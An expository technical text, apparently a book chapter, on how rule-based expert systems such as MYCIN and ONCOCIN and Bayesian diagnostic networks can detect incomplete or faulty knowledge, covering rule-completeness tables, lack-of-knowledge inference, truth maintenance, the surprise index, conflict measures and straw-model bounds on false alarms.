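TEIRESIAS also had another kind of knowledge about rules. *Meta-Level Knowledge* (Davis and Buchanan, 1977) describes *meta-rules*, which determine which ordinary rules MYCIN tries first or skips. For a pelvic abscess, for example, one meta-rule puts the rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae ahead of those that mention another group of bacteria. Meta-rules select rules by how useful they are likely to be in a case, not by whether they are valid, so they can save time but cannot reveal a faulty or missing rule. The MYCIN team found little use for them in practice. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the team's book on the project, MYCIN tried all the relevant rules anyway, so the order seldom mattered.

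### Tabulating the conditions

Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe described a rule checker in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982). Unlike TEIRESIAS, it needed neither a working system nor a patient whose diagnosis had gone wrong. They wrote it for ONCOCIN, a system that advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients in experimental treatment programmes. ONCOCIN's rules set such things as the dose of a drug at each visit.

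The checker first sorts the rules into groups that set the same quantity in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one combination of drugs. For each group, it makes a table of every combination of values for the conditions that the rules mention. It then looks for four faults. Two rules that apply to the same situation *conflict* if they give different results and are *redundant* if they give the same result. One rule *subsumes* another if both give the same result but the second has extra conditions, so that the first applies whenever the second does. If no rule covers a combination in the table, a rule is *missing*.

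In their example, someone had just added one rule to the group that sets the dose of the drug cytoxan and deleted another. The rules depended on three conditions, which gives eight combinations.

| Blood counts allow full dose? | First cycle of chemotherapy? | First cycle since radiation? | Rules that apply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 80 | covered |
| no | yes | yes | 67 and 667 | redundant |
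| yes | yes | no | 76 (default) | covered |
| no | yes | no | none | missing |
| yes | no | yes | 82 | covered |
| no | no | yes | 69 and 600 | conflict |
| yes | no | no | 76 (default) | covered |
| no | no | no | none | missing |

Rule 76 also fits the rows for rules 80 and 82, but the checker does not count this as a conflict because rule 76 is a default that ONCOCIN uses only when no ordinary rule applies. Rules 69 and 600 do conflict. Both limit the dose to 250 milligrams per square metre of body surface or the previous dose, but only rule 69 reduces it further for the patient's low blood counts. In the two rows marked "missing", the blood counts also call for a lower dose, but no rule supplies one. The checker can print each missing rule in English with its conditions filled in, so the expert only has to supply the dose.

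The method works because ONCOCIN treats every value as certain, so each patient belongs in exactly one row. In a system like MYCIN, where a value can be partly believed, several rows may apply at once.

The checker assumes that every combination needs a rule, which is often false. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* (1982), a revised version of the paper, gives pregnant men and alcoholic infants as examples of combinations that need none. Among the apparent inconsistencies, only conflicts are certain to be errors. Redundant rules do no immediate harm in ONCOCIN, though someone may later change one and forget the other. In MYCIN, they would cause the same evidence to be counted twice. An expert may even write a subsumed rule on purpose, to add a little weight when an extra condition holds. Suwa and colleagues therefore let the expert decide which reported problems were real.

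ONCOCIN's developers ran the checker repeatedly while building the system. It found missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicting and redundant rules, generally because someone had given a rule the wrong context, which put it in the wrong table. It once proposed a rule for a meaningless combination of conditions, and the discussion that followed improved the knowledge base by revealing that several yes-or-no conditions were really different values of a single one. The specialists and programmers also found the tables much easier to read than a list of rules. Suwa and colleagues gave no counts of the errors found or missed, so their account shows that the checker was useful but not how complete its results were.

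The tables contain only distinctions that some rule already makes. The cytoxan rules distinguish only the first cycle of chemotherapy, so all later cycles share the value "other than 1". If patients needed a special dose in the sixth cycle, a table with every row filled would not show this. The same would be true if the right dose depended on kidney function and no rule in the group mentioned kidneys. Each added yes-or-no condition also doubles the number of combinations in the table, so ten conditions give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million.

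Later programs applied similar checks more widely. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987) describes one, CHECK, that analysed a variety of knowledge bases. The program suggested missing rules and charted which rules depended on which others.

The MYCIN team considered such analysis helpful but insufficient where experts reason by rules of thumb, and thought the best test was to run cases, though the results could be ambiguous. The team counted how often MYCIN used each rule and found that some rules never applied to any test case. The count could not show whether such a rule covered a rare situation, in which case the team left it alone, or contained an error that prevented it from ever applying.

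### Concluding something from silence

A program also needs a policy for questions that its knowledge base does not cover. The simplest is to treat a statement as false unless the program can find or derive it. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter formalised this policy in the late 1970s and called it the closed-world assumption. It suits an airline timetable, which lists every flight.

Assuming that anything unrecorded is false works badly for most subjects. Collins, Warnock and colleagues (1975), in *Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge*, contrast a catalogue of lunar rocks with a store of facts about the United States. If the catalogue lists no basaltic rocks, a program can safely answer that the astronauts brought none back. If the store of facts lists no volcanoes, the right answer may be "I don't know". For SCHOLAR, their program that taught geography by conversation, they proposed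 marking the sets for which its data were complete, such as the countries of South America, and treating all others as open. The mark describes the program's knowledge, not the world, since a set that one person knows completely may be open for another.

SCHOLAR can give an answer between "no" and "I don't know" by using the *lack-of-knowledge inference*. For example, it has no stored answer to whether São Paulo is a port, but it may have stored that some less important cities are ports. If São Paulo were a port, SCHOLAR would probably have that fact too, so the answer is probably no. The inference is stronger when the fact is important and when the program has a lot of information about the subject.

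People make the same inference. In *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, Gentner and Collins (1981) asked 14 students to rate how likely various events were, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). In one scenario, a niece remembers seeing an oriole and a starling but not a robin, and the students judged whether she had seen a robin and forgotten it. When the students had no information about what the person remembered, the average rating across scenarios was 1.26. It fell to −0.10 if a novice on the subject could not recall the event, and to −1.46 if an expert could not. The fall was also larger for memorable events than for unremarkable ones. The experiment did not test how often such inferences are correct.

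A program that used this inference would need some measure of how complete its knowledge of a subject is. Davis had hoped to give MYCIN the same ability, but his count of rules did not reflect how much there was to know. Human judgement provides no ready formula either. In a second experiment, Gentner and Collins tested whether people judge their expertise by how many similar facts they can retrieve, and the results ruled this out.

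Without such a measure, this inference can hide gaps in a system's knowledge. MYCIN's list of 120 organisms included many that were less important than the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, but nobody had added that bacterium. By SCHOLAR's reasoning, MYCIN should have concluded that the bacterium did not exist, because otherwise it would have been on the list.

A program can also infer that it does not know something from the limits on its information and methods. *Circumscriptive Ignorance*, a 1982 paper, partly formalises this inference and applies it to a well-known puzzle in which wise men must each work out the colour of a spot on their own forehead. A wise man who has no way to deduce the answer can conclude that he does not know it, and the others can learn something from his failure. However, everyone in the puzzle knows the possible colours and what each man can see, while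 a doctor who meets a new disease has no such list of possibilities.

### Contradiction as an alarm

A contradiction is a much clearer sign of inadequate knowledge than a failure to reach any conclusion. If a program derives both that a patient is pregnant and that the patient is not, at least one of the rules or facts it used must be false.

This became especially useful in programs that reason from defaults. A doctor, for example, assumes that a blood sample came from the right patient, and withdraws the diagnosis on learning that it did not. Logicians call such reasoning *non-monotonic* because new facts can overturn an earlier conclusion, which never happens in ordinary deductive logic. In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Jon Doyle built a *truth maintenance system* for this kind of reasoning. The system stores the reasons for each belief, including any defaults. When it finds a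 contradiction, it traces those reasons back to the defaults, withdraws one of them and revises whatever depended on it.

Suppose a patient's record says he is male and his blood contains a hormone associated with pregnancy. The program has a rule that men are not pregnant and another that this hormone means pregnancy. It also assumes by default that the sample is his and that the clerk entered his sex correctly. Truth maintenance traces the contradiction to these two defaults, but logic alone cannot determine which is wrong. Both may also be correct, since some testicular tumours produce the same hormone. If the builders entered the hormone rule as a fact rather than a default, the program will attribute the contradiction to the sample or the record and never to that rule.

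A system can also miss a contradiction between two facts because no rule connects them. McCarthy once told MYCIN that a culture came from the amniotic fluid of a male patient, and MYCIN accepted it. MYCIN had a rule that male patients are not pregnant, but evidently none connecting amniotic fluid with pregnancy.

Some contradictions come from assuming that a list is complete. Collins and colleagues describe a person who was asked whether Philadelphia is in New Jersey and answered that it is in Pennsylvania. This answer rules out New Jersey only if there is just one Philadelphia, but there is another in Mississippi. The researchers found that people often assume there is only one example when they can think of only one.

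Certainty factors make conflicting evidence an even weaker sign that the rules are inadequate. MYCIN collects evidence for and against each conclusion before selecting which ones to keep, so conflict is normal. In the original scheme, it subtracted the total evidence against a conclusion from the total for it. A patient with strong evidence on both sides, say 0.8 for and 0.7 against, therefore scores 0.1, the same as a patient with a single piece of weak evidence for the conclusion. Both scores fall below MYCIN's threshold of 0.2 for further consideration, although the first patient's findings badly need an explanation and the second's may not. Davis could name only obvious cases of inconsistency among such rules, such as two identical rules with different strengths.

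The team also relied on overlapping evidence to reduce the effect of errors. Fever and a high white cell count both indicate how serious an infection is, so one wrong reading should make little difference to the answer. This is sensible if the aim is good advice from imperfect data, but combining the evidence also tends to hide disagreements between findings that might have exposed a faulty rule or an unfamiliar illness.

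Probabilities also make contradictions rare. A contradiction arises in a Bayesian network only when the findings have a probability of exactly zero, and modellers often avoid zeros because very few medical findings are impossible.

### The limits the MYCIN team recognised

None of these checks would have caught MYCIN's mistake about cholera. A table of its rules would have had columns for organisms, symptoms and drugs, but none for whether the patient survived long enough for the drug to work. No rule contradicted the recommendation either. A physician could have rejected it and called on TEIRESIAS, but every step would have looked correct, because the patient had cholera and tetracycline would probably kill the bacteria. The debugging dialogue did let an expert report that a result was wrong although the reasoning was right, but Davis included this option only as a last resort, for faults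 in the program that applied the rules. He assumed that the basic approach to the problem was sound.

The MYCIN team acknowledged that this assumption could fail. *Major Lessons from This Work* recommends the approach for problems that fit a "closed world", where a reasonably small vocabulary covers everything needed to describe a case. It lists missing concepts and an inadequate vocabulary among the things that can go wrong, along with bad data and faulty rules. The team could cope with a few wrong or missing rules, mainly by having several lines of reasoning lead to the same conclusion, but it had no comparable remedy for a missing concept.

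MYCIN did about as well as experts when outside specialists judged its advice on a set of difficult cases. This is strong evidence about the infections it was built to treat but little evidence about patients outside that range, so the evaluation would not easily have exposed a deeper fault. The team saw that its own repairs might miss such a fault too. When MYCIN performed badly, they were always tempted to add another rule or parameter before reconsidering the whole framework, so they expected to be slow to discover how to correct its fundamental limitations.

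## Measuring surprise and conflict in the evidence of one case

Before it relies on a posterior, a program that uses a Bayesian network can check how probable the evidence was under the model. The hard part is deciding how low that probability must be to matter.

Laskey gives the example of a weighted coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The most likely sequence of ten tosses is ten heads, yet even this has a probability of only 0.35. Such probabilities shrink quickly as the number of variables grows. Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues (1993) describe a network for diagnosing heart disease in newborn babies. After three findings about one baby, the most probable combination of values for all the variables had a probability of 0.0029. A program that raised an alarm whenever a probability fell below a fixed threshold would raise one for every patient with a long enough record.

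A small example will help compare the alternatives. A machine is either running normally (0) or overheating (1), each with a prior probability of 50%. Two sensors each report the true state 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. The probability that the first reads 1 and the second reads 0 is $0.5 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$.

| First sensor | Second sensor | Joint probability | Posterior probability of overheating |
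|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4525 | 99.7% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4525 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0475 | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0475 | 50% |

When the sensors disagree, the posterior is 50%, the same as before anyone read them. An operator who saw only this figure could not tell contradictory readings from no readings.

### The surprise index

In a 1976 paper on diagnosing combinations of diseases, J. D. F. Habbema proposed comparing the observed outcome with the others that could have occurred. Habbema's surprise index is the total probability, under the assessed model, of all outcomes no more probable than the one observed:

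$$S(e) = \sum_{e' :\; P^a(e') \,\le\, P^a(e)} P^a(e').$$

A low index means a surprising outcome. For ten tosses of the weighted coin, it gives sensible answers where the raw probability does not.

| Tails in the sequence | Probability of that exact sequence | Surprise index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.039 | 65% |
| 2 | 0.0043 | 26% |
| 3 | 0.00048 | 7.0% |
| 4 | 0.000053 | 1.3% |

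Habbema suggested raising an alarm when the index falls below a threshold between 1% and 10%. The index is 100% when the two sensors agree. When they disagree, it is 9.5%, the combined probability of the two ways they can disagree. Disagreement would raise an alarm at a threshold of 10% but not at 5%.

If the model is correct, an index at or below the 5% threshold occurs in at most 5% of cases. An outcome's index is the combined probability of all outcomes no more probable than itself. For the most probable outcome with an index of 5% or less, this total includes every other outcome with such an index, so the probability of getting any of them is at most 5%.

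This limits the false alarms, but most alarms may still be false. Suppose the background assumptions fail in one case in a thousand, and the index always falls below 5% when they do. A thousand cases would then produce about one real alarm and up to fifty false ones. Lowering the threshold to 1% would cut the false alarms to ten at most, but it would also miss some of the cases where the assumptions fail. An alarm is a reason to look further, because a program that refused to answer after every alarm would mostly refuse patients it could have diagnosed correctly.

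The index also depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. Suppose a blood test comes back normal for 90% of patients and abnormal for 10%, so an abnormal result has an index of 10%. If the laboratory starts reporting normal results in twenty equally common grades, each grade has a probability of 4.5%. The abnormal result is now the most probable single outcome, and its index rises to 100%, although nothing about the patient or the disease has changed.

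A more practical obstacle is the amount of computation, because an exact calculation has to compare the observed combination with every other combination of the same variables. Thirty variables with two possible values each have more than a billion combinations. Jensen and colleagues concluded that the index was intractable in general.

### Box's predictive check

The statistician George Box arrived at the same quantity in a different way. *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (Box, 1982) restates his theory, published two years earlier, that scientific inference has two parts. *Estimation* is working out unknown quantities on the assumption that the model is right, and *criticism* is checking whether the data could plausibly have come from that model. Box argued that Bayes' rule fully handles estimation but cannot do the most important part of criticism, because the posterior assumes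 the model is right.

For criticism he used the *predictive distribution*, which gives the probability of each possible set of data before anyone collects it. If $\theta$ stands for the model's unknown quantities and $A$ for all its assumptions, including the prior, the predictive distribution is

$$p(y \mid A) = \int p(y \mid \theta, A)\,p(\theta \mid A)\,d\theta.$$

The check is the probability that new data $y$ from this distribution would be no more probable than the data $y_d$ that the investigator observed:

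$$\Pr\{\,p(y \mid A) \le p(y_d \mid A)\,\}.$$

This measure has the same form as the surprise index. Box applied the measure to ten trials with an unknown success rate. The prior was centred on 20% and carried about as much weight as twenty earlier trials. Three successes gave no cause for concern, but eight gave a value of 0.0013, which casts doubt on the model, especially the prior.

Without the check, an analyst would have relied on the posterior and estimated the success rate at about 40%. Box noted that this posterior resembles neither the prior nor the evidence from the data. It is a compromise between two sources that probably should not both be trusted, much like the 50% for the machine with contradictory sensors.

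The problem is worse when the prior is completely rigid. Someone spinning a five-sided top that looks balanced may be certain that each side comes up 20% of the time, in which case no data can change the estimate. The check still works, and here it is the standard significance test, with a p-value of about 0.00008 for eight successes in ten spins.

Comparing the posterior probabilities of several listed models cannot reveal that a much better model is missing from the list. Box gave an example of this in reply to the objection that a good Bayesian would simply make such a comparison. Three models have posterior probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, but a fourth model, which nobody has thought of, is a thousand times more probable given the data than the other three together. Had the investigator included it, the third model's probability would have been about 0.001. Checking how well the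 third model predicted the data would very likely reveal the problem, and might also suggest what the fourth model should be.

The check does not show which part of the model is at fault, because it covers the whole model at once. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, therefore call it a "portmanteau" check and recommend adding narrower checks, each based on a feature of the data that a particular fault would disturb. For example, an investigator who suspects that the laboratory's temperature is affecting the measurements can test whether they vary with it.

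The check is also less informative when the prior is vague. *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* notes that almost any data will be plausible under a very diffuse prior. In Box's ten trials, for example, if the prior treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then every number of successes from zero to ten has the same predictive probability, and the check returns 100% for all of them.

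Statisticians tried to avoid this by predicting the data from the posterior instead of the prior. But that uses the data twice, once to fit the model and once to test it, so the model tends to look better than it is.

### Laskey's ratio and the likelihood principle

Laskey suggested a different yardstick, the probability that the model gives the evidence on average:

$$R(e) = \frac{P^a(e)}{E[P^a(E)]}, \qquad E[P^a(E)] = \sum_{e'} P^a(e')^2.$$

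The average weights each outcome's probability by how often that outcome occurs, which is why the probabilities are squared. For the two sensors the average is 0.414, so agreement has a ratio of 1.09 and disagreement a ratio of 0.11. Ten heads from the weighted coin have a ratio of 2.5, so the result is not unusual by this measure either.

However, the ratio becomes misleading as the findings accumulate. In a hundred tosses, the coin should produce ten tails on average. A sequence with exactly ten tails is as typical as any, yet its ratio is about 0.000003. This is because sequences with very few tails are individually far more probable, so they raise the average probability even though they hardly ever occur. Comparing logarithms avoids this problem, because the logarithm of a typical sequence's probability stays close to the average logarithm.

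Both the ratio and the surprise index depend on outcomes that did not occur. This seems to violate the *likelihood principle*, which Laskey describes as a central tenet of Bayesian theory. According to the principle, all that matters in weighing hypotheses is how probable each one made the observed data.

Suppose a meter reads 7, and two models each gave this reading a probability of 5%. The first model treated twenty readings as equally likely, while the second gave the remaining 95% to a single reading, 3. The surprise index is 100% under the first model and 5% under the second. Yet both models gave the actual reading the same probability, so by the likelihood principle it does not favour either model.

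Laskey replied that the principle applies to the agent's "true" model, which expresses everything the agent believes. The assessed model only approximates the true one, and data that never occurred may be relevant to whether the approximation is still tenable.

This reply seems right, but it does not justify reading a low index as the probability that the model is right. In the exact calculation, the evidence affects $\varepsilon^*$, the probability that the background assumptions have failed, only through the ratio $P^o(e)/P^a(e)$, so unobserved outcomes have no effect. If a faulty meter would show all twenty readings equally often, $P^o(7)$ is also 5%, and the reading does not change $\varepsilon^*$, even though the second model's index is 5%. A low index can still help a system decide where to direct its effort.

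### Estimating the index

Laskey thought the ratio, like the surprise index, would be intractable for typical networks. But an approximation may be enough, because the program only needs to estimate whether the index is below its threshold.

Zagorecki, Kozniewski and Druzdzel (2015), in *An Approximation of Surprise Index as a Measure of Confidence*, had autonomous vehicles in mind. Such a vehicle might have separate networks for its propulsion, electronics and sensors, and would need to identify which one fits the current error messages. Raw probabilities can't be used for this because they depend on the number of variables in each network. A particular sequence of five fair coin tosses has a probability of 1/32, and a sequence of twenty has a probability of about one in a million, but both models describe the coin equally well.

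Their method uses the fact that a complete case's probability is a product with one factor from each node's table. Its logarithm is a sum of many terms, and such sums often follow a normal distribution approximately. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\log P^a$ over cases generated by the model, then

$$S(e) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\log P^a(e) - \mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

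where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations from its mean. When the program cannot compute $\mu$ and $\sigma$ exactly, it can generate random cases from the network, keep only the variables observed in the present case, and estimate both quantities from those.

Zagorecki and colleagues gave no figures for the method's accuracy. They also changed the definition slightly, counting only outcomes strictly less probable than the observed one. Under the new definition, every sequence of fair coin tosses has an index of 0, as though each were as surprising as possible. The change also removes the limit on false alarms. When the two sensors disagree, the strict index is 0 and the normal approximation gives 0.1%, so even a threshold of 1% would raise an alarm in 9.5% of ordinary cases. The two definitions usually give closer results when there are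 many findings with varied probabilities, which is also when the normal approximation works best.

The program can estimate the index more simply, without assuming a normal distribution, by calculating the fraction of the random cases that are no more probable than the observed case. With a thousand random cases and a true index of 5%, the typical error is about 0.7 percentage points, which is small enough for thresholds of this size. But each check takes up to a thousand extra calculations, because the program has to work out the probability of each random case.

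### The conflict measure

Jensen and colleagues looked for a check that would take almost no extra work. They reasoned that correct findings from one coherent case should fit together, so that their joint probability exceeds the product of their separate probabilities. Their *conflict measure* compares the two:

$$\mathrm{conf}(x_1, \ldots, x_k) = \log_2 \frac{P^a(x_1)\,P^a(x_2)\cdots P^a(x_k)}{P^a(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_k)}.$$

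A positive value indicates a possible conflict. The numerator is the joint probability that the findings would have if they were independent, so the measure in effect compares the assessed model with a very simple model that assumes independence. The logarithm has base 2, so the unit is the bit, and each additional bit halves the findings' joint probability relative to independence.

Each reading of each sensor has a probability of 0.5, so the numerator is 0.25 for any pair of readings. The conflict when the sensors disagree is

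$$\log_2 \frac{0.25}{0.0475} = 2.4 \text{ bits},$$

and when they agree it is $\log_2 (0.25/0.4525) = -0.86$ bits. The disagreement that disappeared from the posterior is plainly visible here.

*Analyses in Bayesian Networks* (Kjærulff, 2005) explains the measure in terms of correlation. Two findings are positively correlated if learning one raises the probability of the other, and negatively correlated if it lowers it. Negatively correlated findings can support opposite conclusions and cancel each other out. Kjærulff expects a flawed finding to be negatively correlated with the sound ones, and in medicine a single such finding can completely mislead an investigation.

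The measure takes little computation because a program that updates a Bayesian network already produces nearly everything the measure needs. The probability of each separate finding is available before the findings are entered, and their joint probability is the total the program divides by to get the posteriors. Jensen and colleagues used HUGIN, which stores a network as overlapping clusters of variables and passes information between them. HUGIN can obtain the joint probability of a set of findings by comparing one cluster's total before and after the findings are entered. Jensen and colleagues reported that the extra time and memory were negligible.

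Laskey describes an equally simple method for programs that take in findings one at a time. Before entering each finding, the program records the probability it currently assigns to that finding. It then multiplies these probabilities to get the joint probability of all the findings. Suppose the first sensor reads 1, which had a probability of 0.5, and the program now assigns a probability of 0.095 to the second sensor reading 0. If the second sensor does read 0, the joint probability is $0.5 \times 0.095 = 0.0475$, and the program doesn't need to consider any other combination of readings.

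Jensen and colleagues applied the measure to Mr Holmes, whose burglar alarm was ringing while the seismometer in his house showed no vibration. The conflict was 4.5 bits, so the two findings were about 23 times less probable together than if they had been unrelated. The surprise index was 3%, within Habbema's suggested range of thresholds. Holmes could therefore take a warning from either measure, but not from the posterior probabilities of burglary and earthquake.

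### Tracing the conflict to its source

An alarm is more useful if it comes with an indication of where to look. The conflict measure has a convenient property here. Suppose three findings $x$, $y$ and $z$ reach a cluster from one side and two findings $u$ and $v$ reach it from the other. The total then separates exactly into three parts:

$$\mathrm{conf}(x,y,z,u,v) = \mathrm{conf}(xyz,\,uv) + \mathrm{conf}(x,y,z) + \mathrm{conf}(u,v).$$

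The first term on the right treats $xyz$ as one combined finding and $uv$ as another. Jensen and colleagues call this term the *local conflict*, because it measures how badly the two groups fit together where they meet. The total on the left is the *global conflict*. HUGIN can calculate both at every cluster as it propagates the findings through the network.

Suppose our machine has four sensors, two on the left and two on the right. Both left-hand sensors read 1 and both right-hand sensors read 0. The sensors within each pair agree, with a conflict of −0.86 bits. The local conflict between the pairs is 6.5 bits, so the global conflict is $6.5 - 0.86 - 0.86 = 4.8$ bits. The posterior is still 50%, but an engineer could see at once from the conflict values that the trouble lies between the two sides of the machine.

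The most informative trial used the part of MUNIN that covers one muscle of the thumb. When Jensen and colleagues entered what should have been a complete set of normal findings, the global conflict was 23.3 bits, meaning the findings were about ten million times less probable together than if they had been independent. The local values pointed to cluster 45, and the evidence arriving from clusters 15 and 17 also appeared to conflict. MUNIN's builder had supplied a wrong signal amplitude, which entered the network at cluster 15. With the right value, the global conflict fell to −1.5 bits, and no local value was above zero.

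They then entered typical findings for a patient with a moderate muscle disease. The values were strongly negative, meaning the findings fitted together well even though the patient was ill. This matters because a check that treated illness itself as a conflict would be useless to a doctor.

In the last test, they entered a healthy patient's findings and added the same disease as if someone had observed it. The disease was compatible with a couple of the normal findings taken alone but conflicted with the whole set. A doctor could use the measure this way to test a suspected diagnosis against the evidence.

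The measure detected a real mistake by the person who knew the network best, not a wrong amplitude planted as a test, which counts in the method's favour. But the trial covered only a few sets of findings and did not measure how many errors the check would miss or how often it would raise a false alarm. Spiegelhalter and colleagues also considered conflict in the evidence an extremely useful reason to doubt a system's conclusions when a case has a bizarre combination of features.

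*Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs* describes a related statistical method, used by Marshall and Spiegelhalter in 2007, that finds the source of a conflict by splitting a node into two copies. One part of the evidence determines the first copy, the rest determines the second, and a test shows whether the copies are compatible. If we split the machine's state when its two sensors disagree, one copy has a 95% probability of overheating and the other has 5%. The method can test any quantity of interest, including one that nobody can observe directly. *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* extends it to estimates of HIV prevalence that combine many indirect sources of data. Each split needs a separate calculation, whereas HUGIN obtains the conflict values while updating the network.

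### False and missing alarms

A positive conflict does not always mean that the model is wrong. Laskey constructed a correct model of two variables, each with three values, in which the conflict is positive more often than not.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.1125 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| $x_2$ | 0.1125 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| $x_3$ | 0.11 | 0.1125 | 0.1125 |

The five combinations with a probability of 0.11 are each slightly less probable than they would be under independence. Together they have a probability of 0.55, so an alarm that went off at every positive value would go off in most cases even when nothing was wrong. The positive values are tiny, however, at most 0.03 bits. Laskey also showed that when the model is correct, very large values are improbable and the average conflict is never positive. For the two sensors, the average is −0.55 bits.

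So the sign of the conflict means little by itself, and a program needs a threshold above which the value should cause concern. Jensen and colleagues said that setting this threshold required more work. The right threshold depends on the network. A threshold of 2 bits would raise an alarm in 9.5% of ordinary cases from the two sensors, but never in Laskey's table.

The opposite danger is that agreement elsewhere hides a serious conflict. Suppose a factory has four machines, unrelated to one another, each with its own pair of sensors. One pair disagrees and the other three agree. The global conflict is

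$$2.40 - 3 \times 0.86 = -0.17 \text{ bits},$$

which looks perfectly healthy. With a hundred findings that mostly support each other, a single bad one could easily disappear into the total. The local values would reveal the problem in the factory, as long as each pair of sensors meets somewhere in the network before the totals are combined.

A program cannot always count on this, because the groups depend on how it arranges its clusters. Kjærulff gives a version of the Holmes example in which it is also raining heavily. Converted to bits, the conflict between the alarm and the seismometer as a pair is 4.4. But if the program first combines the alarm with the rain, the conflict within that group is −0.65 and the local conflict with the seismometer is only 0.31. The total is −0.35 however the program groups the findings, and neither part is high. The low total is appropriate here, since the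 rain points to a flood that could have set off the alarm, but the same arrangement could just as easily hide a broken instrument. Jensen and colleagues recognised this dependence on the arrangement of clusters as a defect and wanted to remove it.

The conflict measure can also fail to detect improbable findings that the surprise index detects. If there is only one finding, the numerator and denominator are equal, so the conflict is zero even if the finding had a probability of one in a million. The conflict is also zero when there are several very improbable findings that are independent under the model.

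Box's ten trials show that the two measures can point in opposite directions. Eight successes had a predictive check of 0.0013. If we treat each trial as a separate finding, the conflict for any one sequence with eight successes is −3.9 bits, which suggests excellent agreement. Both figures are correct. The successes support one another, because each one makes a high success rate, and therefore another success, more probable. They fit poorly with the prior, but the prior is not one of the findings. A program with enough computing time for both measures therefore has good reason to use both.

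Kozniewski (2019), in *Self-Confidence Measures of a Decision Support System Based on Bayesian Networks*, tested whether measures of this general kind could predict when a classifier would be wrong. The results suggested that they may indicate possible mistakes. This is encouraging, but a classifier can also be wrong about a case that its model covers well, so predicting errors is not quite the same task as recognising cases the model doesn't cover.

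Some cases that the model does not cover produce evidence that looks normal. If a short circuit forces both sensors to read 1, the surprise index is 100%, the conflict is −0.86 bits and the posterior probability of overheating is 99.7%. The figures are the same when overheating causes both sensors to read 1, so no calculation from the two readings and this model can tell the two cases apart.

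## Comparing the model with a deliberately simple rival

Jensen and colleagues justified their conflict measure by intuition. Laskey showed that the measure is a special case of a more general method, and proved a limit on that method's false alarms that holds for every network.

The method compares the assessed model with a straw model, a simple rival with its own distribution $P^s$ over the same evidence. The rival only has to be easy to compute and likely to fit better than the assessed model in some of the cases that the assessed model does not cover. The score is

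$$c = \log_2 \frac{P^s(e)}{P^a(e)}.$$

$c$ is positive when the straw model gives the evidence a higher probability than the assessed model does. Unlike the surprise index, it depends only on the evidence that occurred. If the straw model gives each finding its usual probability but treats the findings as independent, $P^s(e)$ is the product of the separate probabilities and $c$ equals the conflict measure. Laskey explained that this rival is useful because each disease in a diagnostic network makes certain findings tend to occur together. If the findings fit better as unrelated events, they are probably not typical of any disease in the model.

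An ordinary statistical test also compares a model with a rival, but the statistician usually considers the rival a plausible description of the world. A system that hasn't yet built a better model has no such rival to use.

### A limit on false alarms

Suppose the assessed model is correct. The average value of the ratio $P^s(e)/P^a(e)$ is then

$$\sum_{e:\,P^a(e)>0} P^a(e)\,\frac{P^s(e)}{P^a(e)} \;=\; \sum_{e:\,P^a(e)>0} P^s(e) \;\le\; 1.$$

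The assessed probabilities cancel, leaving a sum of the straw model's probabilities, which cannot exceed one. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the ratio exceeds $2^K$. Since the ratio is never negative, these cases alone contribute at least $2^K\pi$ to the average. So $2^K\pi \le 1$, and

$$P^a(c > K) \;\le\; 2^{-K}.$$

A score above 5 bits therefore occurs in at most about 3% of the cases that the model covers, and a score above 10 bits in at most one in a thousand. These limits don't depend on the number of variables in the network. Jensen and colleagues had left open how high the conflict must be to matter. A designer can now choose a tolerable rate of false alarms and calculate a threshold that is guaranteed to keep them within that rate.

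The limit can be well above the true rate. When the two sensors on our machine disagree, the ratio is $0.25/0.0475 = 5.26$, so a ratio this high should occur in at most $1/5.26 = 19\%$ of ordinary cases. This limit is twice the true rate, 9.5%, because the independence model assigns only half its probability to disagreement. A rival that assigned all its probability to disagreement, 50% to each form, would have a ratio of 10.5 and a limit of exactly 9.5%.

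Laskey extended the result to a world in which the background assumptions sometimes fail. If they fail with probability $\varepsilon$, the score stays at or below $K$ with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)(1-2^{-K}).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $K = 10$, this is 99.8%. Out of a million cases, about a thousand would be uncovered and at most 976 would be false alarms. If the straw model detected every uncovered case, at least half the alarms would be real. But the result holds whatever happens when the assumptions fail, so it does not show that the straw model will detect any uncovered cases.

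Statisticians know the same limit in other forms. *ALL-IN meta-analysis* (2021) quotes Richard Royall's summary that strong evidence "cannot be misleading very often". In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (2022), Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues explain it as a bet. A sceptic pays one dollar for a ticket that returns $P^s(e)/P^a(e)$ dollars. If the assessed model is right, the ticket returns at most one dollar on average, so the sceptic will rarely turn one dollar into a thousand. A sceptic who does so has good reason to doubt the model.

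The betting version also covers evidence that arrives piece by piece. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) shows that the chance of the ratio ever reaching $2^K$ is at most $2^{-K}$, however long the betting continues. A diagnostic program can therefore recalculate its score after each new test result and raise an alarm the first time the score reaches the threshold, without increasing the limit on the chance of a false alarm.

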